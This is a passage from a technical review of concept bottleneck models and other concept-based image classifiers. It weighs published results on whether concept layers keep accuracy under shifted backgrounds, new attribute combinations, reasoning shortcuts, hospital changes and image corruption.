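An optional fourth term, the concept orthogonal loss, acts on those shared features. It makes the feature vectors of two pictures more similar if the pictures have the same value for a concept, and closer to perpendicular if the values differ.

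The table gives accuracies, so higher is better. The last column averages over seven kinds of image corruption, including blur, snow and fog.

| Model | Ordinary CUB | Colors as in training | Colors changed | Corrupted images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 82.3% | 86.9% | 27.7% | 63.3% |
| Independent CBM | 76.0% | 81.1% | 30.9% | 62.3% |
| Sequential CBM | 76.3% | 81.2% | 30.8% | 61.8% |
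| Joint CBM | 80.1% | 83.6% | 32.9% | 63.4% |
| CEM | 82.5% | 84.0% | 34.0% | 63.6% |
| Coop-CBM | 83.6% | 84.9% | 35.4% | 64.6% |
| Coop-CBM with orthogonal loss | 84.1% | 85.8% | 36.2% | 64.9% |
| Post-hoc CBM | 78.4% | not reported | 33.4% | 62.7% |
| Label-free CBM | 81.0% | not reported | 33.8% | 63.9% |

The results point in the same direction as those on TravelingBirds. Every concept model was less accurate than the standard model when the colors matched and more accurate when they changed. But the gains were much smaller, at 3 to 5 points for ordinary CBMs. The reported spreads are mostly 2 to 3 points, so the advantage of the independent and sequential models is uncertain. A plain color may be easier to learn than a type of scene, in which case making the shortcut harder to learn would help less.

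The standard model's scores on the two color test sets are also hard to reconcile. If 80% of the pictures in the first set have the expected color, then its score of 86.9% means that it recognized at least a third of the birds on an unexpected color. With the same accuracy on each kind of picture, it should have scored at least 54% on the second set, where 30% of the pictures have the expected color, but it scored 27.7%. Either the unexpected colors in the second set were much more misleading, or the percentages measure something other than what they appear to. The ranking of the models may well still be right, but the sizes of the gaps between them are hard to interpret.

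Coop-CBM scored 2.5 points higher than the joint CBM after the background changed, which is also a little surprising. Its extra predictor trains the features to encode anything that identifies the species, including the color, and this should strengthen the shortcut. The higher score might be because its features are better overall, since coop-CBM was also more accurate than the joint CBM on ordinary CUB.

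On corrupted images, the ordinary CBMs did no better than the standard model. Coop-CBM beat the standard model by 1.3 points, the same as its lead on clean CUB images. On tumor images, it led by 2.3 points on clean images and 2.2 on corrupted ones. In both cases, coop-CBM was slightly more accurate to begin with and kept its lead, so these results don't show that it was more resistant to corruption. On animal photographs, its lead grew from 0.4 points on clean images to 1.6 on corrupted ones.

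Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou also tested a shortcut in photographs of faces. The task was to tell men from women, and in the training data blond hair was associated with women. When the test set had more blond men, the joint CBM scored 80.1% and the standard model 76.3%. The independent and sequential CBMs scored 76.2% and 76.1%, no better than the standard model. Their encoders learn from concept labels alone, so this result suggests that concept labels and a bottleneck are not enough to remove a shortcut.

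Their last test added random noise to the concept labels in training and tied the amount of noise to groups of 20 species, so the noise itself carried information about the species. The joint CBM scored 71.0% on CUB, down from 80.1% in the ordinary setting, and coop-CBM scored 71.9%, down from 83.6%. A standard network doesn't use concept labels, so noise in them can't affect it. A concept layer that removes one source of misleading correlations can therefore add another through its labels.

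### Does a bypass let the background back in?

On TravelingBirds, the information that reaches the label predictor through a bypass could include the scene, so a strict bottleneck should have an advantage.

In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) compared eight concept models on the dataset. They ran each model once with all 112 concepts and once with only 22, which covered seven groups such as bill shape and tail pattern. They published these results as charts, which show the order of the models more clearly than the sizes of the gaps between them.

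With all 112 concepts and the scenes unchanged from training, the most accurate models were CEMs and their close relatives, all of which have a bypass. After the scenes changed, the ranking was different. Without human corrections, an ordinary CBM and a probabilistic CBM (ProbCBM), which represents each concept by a distribution over vectors instead of a single score, both did better than MixCEM. MixCEM, the paper's own design, is a CEM variant that reduces its bypass when its prediction of a concept is uncertain. It did better than IntCEM, a CEM trained to respond well to corrections.

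Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that ProbCBM does well because it uses the same learned vectors for a concept in every picture, whereas a CEM's vectors can also contain information about the background. The same explanation applies to an ordinary CBM, which passes only concept scores to its label predictor.

This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fit the result of a hybrid CBM, which also beat MixCEM on the changed scenes even though its unnamed units could encode the scene. Perhaps those units learned little because the 112 concepts were enough to identify the species. ProbCBM also differs from the other models in how it is trained and how it predicts a label from concepts, so its shared vectors are not the only possible reason for its score.

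With only 22 concepts, MixCEM was the most accurate model both before and after the scenes changed. Strict bottlenecks lose a lot of accuracy when concepts are missing, even without a shift. On ordinary CUB, cutting the list from 112 concepts to 22 lowered the plain CBM's accuracy from 71.0% to 56.5%, but the CEM's only from 76.7% to 74.4%. Whether a bypass helps on TravelingBirds therefore depends heavily on how complete the concept list is.

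The evidence from colored backgrounds is weaker and somewhat different. The CEM scored about a point higher than the joint CBM after the change, well within the spread. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou also gave the concept loss a much lower weight in their CEM than its inventors had, and they acknowledge that this may have skewed the results. The results from their post-hoc models fit the bypass explanation better. Adding a bypass to the post-hoc CBM raised its accuracy on ordinary CUB from 78.4% to 80.9% but lowered it on changed colors from 33.4% to 32.1%.

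Choosing between these models in practice would be difficult. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tuned their models on validation pictures that kept the training scenes, as anyone who didn't know a shift was coming would have to. The CEM family looks best on such pictures.

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments shows whether the gain comes from the bottleneck or from the concept labels. The auxiliary-loss model could help separate the two, but Koh and colleagues ran it only on unshifted data.

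It is hard to guess how a model trained on concept labels without a bottleneck would have done on TravelingBirds. The labels should help it too, but its species predictor could still use whatever the features retain about the scene. If its error were near the bottleneck model's 48%, the labels would account for the improvement and the bottleneck would be unnecessary for robustness, whereas an error near the standard model's 63% would mean the improvement depends on the bottleneck. Both outcomes seem possible, as does something in between.

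Coop-CBM nearly includes this auxiliary-loss control. Its extra predictor h shares features with a concept encoder and predicts the species without going through the concepts. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou would only have needed to record h's accuracy on the changed colors, but they report results just for the final prediction. The comparison by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues doesn't include an auxiliary-loss model either.

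The post-hoc and label-free CBMs can't fill the gap. They beat the standard model by about 6 points on changed colors, but they use different concepts, and the label-free one also learns from CLIP, which was trained on a huge number of other pictures. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou themselves consider the comparison unfair.

No published study appears to compare a CBM with an auxiliary-loss model or with a standard robust-training method on TravelingBirds or the colored backgrounds. The omission is odd for the latter, because Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou loosely modeled that test on one from the paper on invariant risk minimization, a training method designed for this kind of problem. In the colored-background dataset, one fifth of the training pictures break the link between species and color, so researchers could directly try a method that gives those pictures extra weight.

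TravelingBirds is harder for such methods. Every cuckoo in the training set appears on a forest path, so there are no exceptions to give more weight to. A model needs extra information to learn that the path doesn't matter. Concept labels are one source, and they take little work to collect if an expert can fill in one list per species, since 200 species and 112 concepts require only 22,400 entries.

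CUB also includes outlines of the birds, which Koh and colleagues used to cut the birds out of their original photos. Anyone with the outlines could paste each training bird onto many random scenes, or remove most of the scene. *QPM* (2025), which tests an interpretable classifier without human-named concepts, crops its TravelingBirds pictures to the bird before training, so its accuracy can't be compared with that of Koh and colleagues' models. Two other papers on interpretable image classifiers, *Q-SENN* (2023) and *AIM* (2025), also use TravelingBirds to measure robustness. For a practitioner who has outlines, the useful comparison would be between a CBM and an ordinary network trained on birds with randomized backgrounds.

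## Are known concepts recognised in new combinations?

TravelingBirds shows bird species from training against new backgrounds. Each species keeps the same concepts it had in training, so an encoder can score well by recognizing the species and predicting its usual concepts. This shortcut would no longer work if the bird itself were changed, for example by giving a Blue Jay a yellow crown. An encoder trained on CUB has seen Blue Jays and yellow crowns, but not together.

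### Recognizing animals from a description

*Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer* (Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling, 2009) proposed using a list of attributes, the older word for concepts, to recognize animals that a model had never seen. Lampert and colleagues assembled more than 30,000 images of 50 kinds of animal, with 85 attributes, and tested the idea on different animals from those used in training. This task of recognizing unseen classes is now called zero-shot learning.

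Their method, direct attribute prediction (DAP), trains one classifier per attribute on the known animals. For a new image x, it picks the class c with the highest value of

∏ₘ p(aₘᶜ | x) / p(aₘᶜ)

Here aₘᶜ is the value of attribute m in the description of class c. The numerator is the attribute classifier's probability for that value, and the denominator is the share of training classes that have it. Suppose the classifiers give an image a probability of 0.8 for "striped" and 0.1 for "lives in water", and that 20% of the training classes are striped and 30% live in water. A zebra, which is striped and lives on land, scores (0.8/0.2) × (0.9/0.7) ≈ 5.1. A dolphin, which is unstriped and lives in water, scores (0.2/0.8) × (0.1/0.3) ≈ 0.08. DAP is essentially a CBM whose label predictor is built from written class descriptions instead of learned.

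In *Zero-Shot Learning* (2017), Xian, Lampert and colleagues later compared DAP with a dozen other methods, using the same image features for each. DAP scored 57.1% on the usual ten held-out animals. But the network that produced the features had already trained on six of them, including the leopard and the giant panda, as ImageNet classes. On ten animals the network had not trained on, DAP scored 44.1%.

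They also changed the question. In the usual test, the model knows that the animal is new and chooses only among the new classes. In use, it would have to consider the known classes as well. The results on CUB, with 50 new species, were:

| Method | New birds, choosing among the 50 new species | New birds, choosing among all 200 | Known birds, choosing among all 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DAP | 40.0% | 1.7% | 67.9% |
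| IAP | 24.0% | 0.2% | 72.8% |
| ALE | 54.9% | 23.7% | 62.8% |

With all 200 species available, DAP misnamed almost every new bird. On the animal images its accuracy on new classes was 0.0%.

Indirect attribute prediction (IAP) estimates which known species a bird resembles and then looks up the attributes of those species. It is a useful comparison because a CBM on CUB may be doing the same thing implicitly. DAP beat IAP by 16 points when only new species were allowed as answers, so DAP's attribute classifiers had probably learned something beyond resemblance to known birds. But that wasn't nearly enough to maintain DAP's accuracy once known species were also allowed. ALE, which learns how well an image matches a whole description instead of using separate attribute classifiers, kept much more of its accuracy but still lost more than half.

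DAP's scoring rule may be partly to blame. *Complementary Attributes* (2018) reports that adding each attribute's complement to the descriptions raised DAP's combined score on new and known classes by 14.12% on average over five datasets. The attribute predictions are also a problem. Jayaraman and Grauman (2014), in *Zero-Shot Recognition with Unreliable Attributes*, argue that attributes are often harder to learn than the objects that have them. A network trained only on pictures of furry brown bears cannot learn "furry" and "brown" separately.

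Their remedy is to use decision trees that account for the detectors' errors. If the "gray" detector fires on only 60% of gray things, the trees send 60% of the elephant's description down the "gray" branch and the rest down the other. This helped on three datasets. But the error rates come from images of other classes, and a detector that relies on other attributes that usually appear with its own will make more errors on a new animal than those rates suggest.

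### One changed attribute per bird

Zero-shot tests score the final class, so they show only indirectly which attributes a model got wrong. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) tested the concepts directly, using 38,400 synthetic pictures of CUB birds in which one attribute differs from the real species.

An image generator asked for a Blue Jay with a yellow crown tends to produce an ordinary Blue Jay. Bader and colleagues therefore generated two images at once from the same random noise, one from that request and one from an easier request, such as "a bird with a yellow crown". For patterns and bill shapes, the second image showed a species that naturally has the attribute, such as a Song Sparrow for a striped breast. The generator removes noise step by step. In the early steps, they averaged the noise estimates for the two images so that the images developed together, then gradually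 let them separate and kept only the first.

They filtered heavily:

1. They kept 33 species for which an existing bird classifier recognized all 20 unmodified test pictures from the generator.
2. They kept 45 attributes that a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, could identify in real CUB photographs at least 90% of the time.
3. For each pairing of bird and attribute, they generated 500 images, discarded those in which the vision-language model didn't find the new attribute, and kept the 50 it was most confident about. They dropped pairings with fewer than 50 good images, which left 831.
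4. Volunteers checked 40 images per attribute. Bader and colleagues dropped attributes that were clearly present in fewer than 90% of them, along with pairings where the bird had changed too much or had the attribute to begin with.

That left 768 pairings covering 32 attributes, 17 of which are among the 112 concepts that CBMs normally use. In a separate check, volunteers saw three images per pairing and chose the attribute from a list. Four people did the checking in all.

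In the main results below, "added" is how often a model detected the new attribute, and "removed" is how often it correctly classified the original one as absent.

| Model | Added | Removed | All concepts, ordinary CUB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent CBM | 40.8% | 51.6% | 96.7% |
| Joint CBM | 34.3% | 54.0% | 96.9% |
| Independent CBM, labels per photograph | 32.8% | 73.6% | 85.3% |
| Joint CBM, labels per photograph | 27.1% | 67.1% | 86.0% |
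| Independent CBM, graded labels | 12.9% | 94.0% | 85.5% |
| Separate network per concept | 0.4% | 100.0% | 79.4% |
| CEM | 45.7% | 87.2% | 81.3% |
| People | 94.0% | 96.8% | 82.5% |

The figure for people on ordinary CUB measures something different, namely how often one crowdworker's mark agrees with the majority for the species.

Two CBMs with about 97% concept accuracy on ordinary CUB missed a visible, familiar attribute more often than they found it. Bader and colleagues conclude that the models infer concepts from the species. In one example, a CBM given an image of a Blue Jay with a yellow crown returned exactly the concept list of a normal Blue Jay.

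### How bad is 40.8%?

Bader and colleagues compare these scores with a chance level of 50% and note that every CBM falls below it. That comparison is misleading because only about a fifth of CUB's concept values are "present", and the models learn to answer "absent" most of the time. The separate networks were the most extreme, answering "absent" almost every time, which was enough to score 79.4% on ordinary CUB.

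It is fairer to consider the scores on added and removed attributes together, because a model that predicted "present" with probability q regardless of the image would score q on added attributes and 1 − q on removed ones, a total of 100%. The independent CBM's scores sum to 92.4%, the joint CBM's to 88.3%, the CEM's to 132.9% and people's to 190.8%. The independent CBM predicted "present" in 48.4% of cases where the attribute had been removed and 40.8% of cases where it had been added.

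This correction is rough because the added and removed attributes differ. If the removed ones are more common in CUB, a model that predicted only from base rates would also fall below 100%. Still, the ordinary CBMs show no sign of using the changed part of the bird, which seems to me a worse result than one would infer from the 40.8%.

Species lookup can't be the whole explanation, though. A CBM that always returned the original species' concepts would score 0% on both added and removed attributes, but the independent CBM dropped the original attribute in about half the pictures. It may have returned a different species' concepts in some of them, because volunteers found that for 6 of the 33 species, no more than half the pictures still looked like the original bird.

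The CEM did best. However, its 81.3% accuracy on ordinary CUB is barely above that of the networks that always answered "absent", so either its training went badly or its threshold for "present" was wrong. The threshold could also matter for the models with graded labels, which rarely answered "present". Comparing each concept's score before and after the change would avoid this problem, but Bader and colleagues report only yes-or-no accuracy.

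Another objection is that the pictures are synthetic. A CBM trained on photographs might misread generated birds even when no attribute has been swapped. Bader and colleagues don't report the obvious control, which is to test the same CBMs on unmodified birds from the same generator. The bird classifier in their first filtering step did recognize such pictures, which is reassuring, but it was a different network and they chose the species it recognized. The filtering also favored pictures in which the new attribute was easy to see, so unclear images probably don't explain the CBMs' errors.

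The training labels are part of the problem. When every photograph of a species has the same concept labels, inferring the crown from the rest of the bird is the right strategy. Training on labels for individual photographs should discourage this, but CBMs trained this way detected the added attribute even less often. They did report the removed attribute less often, so their two scores sum to 106.4% and 94.2%, slightly better than with species-level labels. The labels for individual photographs are noisy, and for the 17 attributes in the test they agreed with a positive species label only 57.5% of the time.

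SUB tests only the concept encoder. It weakens one explanation of why a concept layer would improve classification under shift, which is that the encoder recognizes each part wherever it appears. It doesn't show that a concept layer makes classification worse, because it has no ordinary network for comparison and doesn't report species accuracy.

### Does broader training help?

Bader and colleagues also tested six vision-language models, including CLIP, that were all trained on far more varied pictures than CUB contains. They gave each model multiple-choice questions, such as which of the listed crown colors best matches the picture, with "none" as an option.

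The best model, EVA-CLIP, chose the added attribute 46.8% of the time, and the weakest 39.2%. Random guessing would get 9.3%, and people got 92.4%. The models' scores are similar to the CBMs' but indicate better recognition, because a model can't do well on a multiple-choice question by answering "absent". The models also chose the original attribute in 18% to 27% of pictures, two to three times as often as guessing would, so they too rely partly on what the bird usually looks like.

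The same models scored only 79% to 80% on ordinary CUB birds, where guessing scores 74.6%, so new combinations may not be their main difficulty. They are weak at naming bird parts in general, and a CBM built on them has that weakness with or without a shift.

### Concepts that appear together

Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, studied the furry-brown-bear problem under controlled conditions. They generated scenes containing two to four of six possible shapes, used the shapes as the concepts, and varied how often two of the shapes appeared together.

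If a torus and an icosphere (a faceted ball) each appear in half the scenes, with correlation r, then exactly one of them appears in a fraction (1 − r)/2 of scenes, or 3% at r = 0.94. A network that detects only the torus, and reports an icosphere whenever a torus is present, would therefore be right about the icosphere in 97% of ordinary test scenes, but in only half of scenes where the shapes appear independently. Heidemann and colleagues' icosphere detector scored 71.9% on such scenes, so it had learned something about the icosphere, but not enough to detect it reliably.

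With plenty of training data, accuracy started to fall when the correlation between the two shapes reached about 0.9. With less data, it started to fall at a lower correlation, presumably because fewer scenes showed one shape without the other. The network usually learned whichever shape was easier. When cubes and cones always appeared together in training, it recognized cones 99.8% of the time and cubes 45.1% of the time in scenes where the shapes appeared independently.

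Cylinder accuracy also fell, to 80.7%, although cylinders weren't correlated with either shape. Cubes and cylinders probably share visual features that the network no longer learned. Training a separate network for each shape raised cylinder accuracy by 18 points but did not improve cube accuracy. Giving extra weight to scenes with only one of the correlated shapes raised the icosphere detector's accuracy from 71.9% to 80.6%, but this is impossible when the correlation is perfect, because no such scenes exist.

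On CUB, the CBM's concept accuracy was also lower for birds that had only one of two strongly correlated concepts. But such pairs are rare. Of the 5,095 pairs Heidemann and colleagues could test, 119 had a correlation above 0.6 and 4,011 had one between −0.2 and 0.2, so pairwise correlations can't explain much of the failure on SUB. A dozen weakly correlated concepts can still identify a species together, and a model can then infer the other concepts from the species.

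Correlation between concepts can help. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (2024) found that correcting concepts by hand improved accuracy more when the concepts were more strongly correlated. When a digit's color is correlated with its number, a CEM can use either property to infer the other, which is an advantage as long as the correlation holds.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

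All the CBMs above had concept labels. Without these labels, a model can fail in a more basic way, even if it has seen every combination.

Neuro-symbolic models combine a network that predicts concepts with logical rules that turn them into an answer. Usually people write the rules, and the training data contain only the final answers. The hope is that correct rules and correct answers will force the concepts to be correct too. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, show that they often don't. A *reasoning shortcut* is a set of learned concepts that fits the training answers as well as possible but doesn't match the real concepts. If β is the rule and α replaces the true concepts c with other ones, α is a shortcut whenever

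β(α(c)) = β(c)

for every c in the training data.

Take their example of a car that must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. One network detects both correctly, and another reports every pedestrian as a red light:

| On the road | Correct concepts | Shortcut concepts | Action in both cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | neither | neither | go |
| Red light | red light | red light | stop |
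| Pedestrian | pedestrian | red light | stop |
| Both | both | red light | stop |

The two networks drive identically, and more data can't distinguish them because the table already covers every situation. But if the same concept detectors are used in an ambulance that may pass red lights but must stop for pedestrians, the ambulance with the shortcut network won't stop for pedestrians, because that network never reports them.

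Marconato and colleagues' theorem gives the number of solutions. An empty road has to map to "neither", the only combination that means "go". Each of the other three situations can map to any of the three combinations that mean "stop". That makes 3³ = 27 ways to fit the training data perfectly, and only one is correct. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces such ambiguity to symmetries in the rules. Here, the rule treats red lights and pedestrians identically.

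Restricting the network helps a great deal. If the pedestrian detector can respond only to pedestrians and the light detector only to lights, each detector has four possible behaviors, and only the correct one of the 16 combinations fits all four rows.

But if pedestrians appear in the training data only when the light is red, the third row, with a pedestrian and a green light, is missing, and a pedestrian detector that never fires also fits the data. A car with that detector will hit a pedestrian who steps out on a green light, even though the rule hasn't changed. Concept labels on the remaining rows would fix this for the restricted network, but they don't determine what an unrestricted network does on the missing row. A CBM trained on CUB is in much the same position with a yellow-crowned Blue Jay.

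These shortcuts were common in Marconato and colleagues' experiments. One task was to add two handwritten digits, and the training data included every pair of digits. Depending on the method, 83% to 100% of the models that added almost perfectly had learned a shortcut. Processing each digit separately with the same network reduced this to zero.

That restriction stopped working when the training set held only 16 of the 100 pairs. One method's F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false detections, was then 99.3 out of 100 on the sums but 0.2 on the digits. Adding some digit labels raised the digit score to only 21.5. In a small task with three pairs of digits, training on sums and products together worked much better, with digit scores above 98 for all three methods, because few wrong readings of the digits give both the right sum and the right product.

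The same thing happened on real driving scenes with 21 concepts. A model trained without concept labels scored 71.4 on actions and 39.4 on concepts. Training with concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 and lowered the action score to 68.2, so anyone choosing by action score would have picked the model with the lower concept score.

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, extend the analysis to CBMs that also learn the label predictor, which leaves even more room for error. Their example asks whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training pairs are even-even, odd-odd and odd-even, but never even-odd. A CBM can reduce each digit to 0 for even or 1 for odd and subtract the second from the first, which gives the correct answers 0, 0 and 1 for the training pairs. For an even digit followed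 by an odd one, it gives the invalid answer −1, so it gets every such pair wrong. Several remedies that work when the rules are fixed often failed when the rules were learned.

*A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) describes some newer methods for cases where the data can't identify the right concepts. They train the model to spread its probability evenly over the concepts that fit equally well. For a pedestrian, the ambulance's network would then give equal probability to "pedestrian" and "red light", which is less useful than identifying the pedestrian but still gives the driver a reason to brake.

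## Do concept layers help in new hospitals, new domains and degraded images?

A hospital that buys a diagnostic model will use it on patients and scanners that the training data didn't cover. Much of the evidence on such shifts comes from medical images, where spurious correlations are common. For example, if most x-rays that show pneumonia come from one hospital, a network can score well by recognizing the hospital.

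### Concepts from medical papers

Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, built ten tests of this kind, five with chest x-rays and five with pictures of skin lesions. Each is a two-class task in which the training images for each class come from a different group, and the test images reverse the pairing. For instance, the positive x-rays might all show men in training and women in the test. The x-ray tests use sex, age, race, the patient's position and the source dataset as the misleading factor. The skin tests use sex, age, skin color, the part of the body and the hospital.

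As on TravelingBirds, a model that relied only on the group would get every test image wrong. Guessing would score 50%.

Their concept model, KnoBo, uses 150 yes-or-no questions as its concepts, such as whether an x-ray shows "ground-glass opacity". They build it in four steps:

1. A search program looks up the class names in 5.5 million articles from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and GPT-4 turns the passages it finds into questions. Each question then serves as a new search query, until there are 150.
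2. A language model reads the clinical reports that accompany 377,110 x-rays in a separate dataset and marks which concepts each report implies. Skin images have no such reports, so GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, wrote captions for 56,590 of them.
3. For each concept, a logistic regression learns to predict those marks from the features of a frozen CLIP model that has had extra training on medical images.
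4. A linear layer learns to predict the label from the 150 concept probabilities.

Only the last step uses the misleading training images. Even there, a language model has a say. It states in advance whether each concept should count for (+1) or against (−1) each label, and the training loss includes a penalty

L_prior = average of |tanh(W) − W_prior|

where W contains the learned weights and W_prior the language model's signs. The function tanh squeezes the weights into the range from −1 to 1 so that the two are comparable.

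Yang and colleagues compared KnoBo with five kinds of model that had the same medical pretraining data. A fine-tuned network adjusts all its weights to the task, while a linear probe fits only a linear classifier on frozen features. Language-shaped learning (LSL) trains the network on KnoBo's concept labels and then fits a linear classifier on its features, so it uses the labels without a bottleneck. A hybrid post-hoc CBM combines KnoBo's concepts with a bypass. LaBo uses a language model to write a new concept list for each dataset.

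The table gives average accuracies. "Ordinary" refers to ten other datasets, five of each kind, with random splits and no deliberate confounding.

| Model | X-rays, training pairing | X-rays, reversed | X-rays, ordinary | Skin, training pairing | Skin, reversed | Skin, ordinary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned network | 96.7% | 17.0% | 70.2% | 95.6% | 47.6% | 84.3% |
| Linear probe | 95.2% | 30.7% | 73.8% | 91.9% | 52.1% | 82.8% |
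| LSL | 86.9% | 55.1% | 67.0% | 88.9% | 59.1% | 77.2% |
| Hybrid post-hoc CBM | 95.2% | 30.6% | 74.7% | 92.2% | 52.0% | 81.7% |
| LaBo | 93.5% | 34.8% | 72.1% | 89.9% | 51.4% | 80.0% |
| KnoBo | 89.7% | 58.8% | 73.1% | 86.0% | 71.9% | 78.1% |

KnoBo's 71.9% is the mean of its five skin results. Yang and colleagues' summary gives 70.5%, which matches neither those results nor the gap they report between the two pairings.

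KnoBo beat the linear probe in all ten reversed tests, usually by a lot, but its absolute accuracy on x-rays was still poor. It averaged 58.8% on them, which is not far above guessing, and scored 38.8% when the misleading factor was age and 45.3% when it was the patient's position. Scores below 50% mean that the model was still partly relying on the misleading factor.

On test data without a distribution shift, KnoBo scored 0.7 points below the linear probe on x-rays and 4.7 points below it on skin lesions. The only captions available for training the skin concept detectors were machine-written, which probably made the detectors worse.

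### How much of the gain comes from the layer?

LSL is close to the auxiliary-loss control that the bird experiments lacked, and it accounts for most of the improvement on x-rays. Accuracy on the reversed pairing rose from 30.7% with the linear probe to 55.1% with LSL, and KnoBo was only 3.7 points higher.

On skin lesions, KnoBo beat the linear probe by an average of 19.8 points, and LSL beat it by 7.0. Most of the gap between KnoBo and LSL comes from the test with different hospitals, where KnoBo scored 77.5% and LSL 27.9%. On the other four skin tests, KnoBo averaged 70.5% and LSL 66.9%.

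KnoBo beat LSL in nine of the ten tests, so the layer probably helps. The exception was the age test on x-rays, where LSL was 15 points ahead. But the comparison doesn't isolate the layer's effect. KnoBo also benefits from information from the language model about which findings indicate disease, and LSL scored 6 points lower than KnoBo even on ordinary x-rays, so its training may have damaged its features in ways unrelated to bottlenecks.

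In tests by Yang and colleagues, the source of the concepts made little difference. They built concept lists from PubMed, medical textbooks, Wikipedia and StatPearls, a medical reference work, and also had GPT-4 write a list without any documents. Averaged over the training and reversed pairings, the five lists scored between 72.0% and 74.3% on x-rays and between 77.1% and 78.4% on skin lesions. The GPT-4 list scored 72.9% and 78.4%, slightly better than the textbook list on both. Two medical students rated all the lists as highly relevant to diagnosis but harder to verify from an image.

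KnoBo's concept detectors mattered more than the penalty on its weights. When Yang and colleagues replaced the detectors with CLIP's similarity between the image and the text of each concept, KnoBo's overall score, which combines the confounded and ordinary datasets, fell by 3.8 points on x-rays and 4.8 on skin lesions. Removing the penalty lowered the score by 2.0 points on x-rays and 0.1 on skin lesions. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Critical Societal Domains* (2024) describes earlier medical tests, with age, gender and hospital as misleading factors, in which results also depended on the underlying model. Results with BioViL, a medical vision-language model, were promising, while MedCLIP, another medical model, did about as well as ordinary CLIP.

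Yang and colleagues found that KnoBo did better than a linear probe given as many randomly chosen features as KnoBo had concepts, so its advantage doesn't come only from having fewer inputs. A stricter control would use medically irrelevant questions, with detectors trained in the same way.

The hybrid model scored 30.6% on reversed x-rays, about the same as the linear probe, even though it had KnoBo's concepts. This is probably because its bypass let it use the shortcut. It also scored its concepts with CLIP instead of KnoBo's trained detectors, which may also have contributed.

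Yang and colleagues blame the other models' failures on a lack of built-in assumptions suited to medical images. They found that linear classifiers fitted to the outputs of untrained networks beat those fitted to raw pixels on everyday photographs but not on medical images. This evidence is rather indirect, because the models that failed in the reversed tests were all pretrained.

A simpler explanation is that KnoBo's detectors were trained on images in which the misleading factor didn't determine the diagnosis, whereas the concept encoder in TravelingBirds was trained on the misleading pictures. KnoBo's concept scores can still partly indicate a patient's group, since some findings are more common in older patients. This may be why KnoBo did so badly when age was the misleading factor.

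### Concept layers on foundation models

Few applications have hundreds of thousands of expert reports to train detectors on. *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts* tests concept layers that need less expert data. They are built on versions of CLIP, a foundation model (a large network pretrained on very broad data). The baselines are a linear probe and zero-shot CLIP, which picks the class whose name best matches the image, without any training on the task.

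The tests cover three kinds of shift. For corruption, the experimenters averaged results over fifteen types, including noise, blur and fog, on small everyday images (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). For misleading backgrounds, they used Waterbirds with every background reversed, and a MetaShift task. In the MetaShift task, the training cats are mostly with sofas or beds and the dogs with benches or bikes, while all the test animals are on shelves. For a real change of hospital, they used Camelyon17, in which models learn to detect cancer in tissue slides from three hospitals and are tested on slides from another.

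The last two columns show accuracy after CONDA, the adaptation method that the paper proposes.

| Shifted data | Zero-shot | Linear probe | Post-hoc CBM | Label-free CBM | Post-hoc with CONDA | Label-free with CONDA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 66.7% | 84.1% | 82.6% | 81.2% | 84.4% | 84.6% |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 51.9% | 55.3% | 51.5% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 54.8% |
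| Waterbirds | 61.1% | 54.1% | 32.0% | 46.2% | 60.7% | 62.7% |
| MetaShift | 94.7% | 80.4% | 84.5% | 83.7% | 93.7% | 93.9% |
| Camelyon17 | 84.6% | 93.7% | 89.7% | 91.8% | 91.2% | 93.2% |

Before adaptation, the linear probe beat both CBMs in four of the five tests. The worst case was Waterbirds. The post-hoc CBM and the linear probe were both about 97% to 98% accurate before the shift, but after it the CBM was 22 points behind the probe and well below chance. Its concepts came from the categories "nature", "color" and "texture", and none described parts of a bird. Predicting from these concepts made the model depend more on the scenery.

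On MetaShift, both CBMs beat the linear probe by 3 to 4 points. This agrees with Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's results on other MetaShift tasks. But zero-shot CLIP was about 10 points better than either CBM, presumably because it was not trained on the misleading photographs.

In Camelyon17, the linear probe scored 92.1% on the familiar hospitals and 93.7% on the new one, so the new hospital was not harder for it. The label-free CBM scored higher than the probe on the familiar hospitals (94.2%) but lower on the new one (91.8%).

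The linear probe also seems to have been poorly tuned. The paper includes a third kind of CBM, whose concept vectors are learned and have no names. It scored 83.9% on clean CIFAR-100, compared with 66.7% for the probe, although the paper describes both as linear classifiers on the same features. A better-tuned probe would probably have beaten the CBMs with named concepts by more.

### Adapting to the new data without labels

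CONDA updates a CBM as batches of unlabeled test images arrive. It needs stand-ins for the missing labels, so it takes the prediction of either zero-shot CLIP or the linear probe, whichever is more confident. It then adapts three parts of the model:

1. *Concept-score alignment* adjusts the concept vectors so that each image's scores look like those of training images from the same class.
2. *Linear-probing adaptation* retrains the label predictor on the stand-in labels.
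3. The *residual concept bottleneck* adds a few new concept vectors, in case the original list was incomplete. A program then uses CLIP to find a name for each.

For the alignment, CONDA minimizes the average over the batch of

log(D_own / D_other)

plus a penalty for moving the concept vectors far from their original values. D_own is the distance between the image's concept scores and the typical scores for its stand-in class, and D_other is the average distance to the typical scores for the other classes. Both distances take into account how much the scores vary within a class. This requires some statistics from the training data but not the training images themselves.

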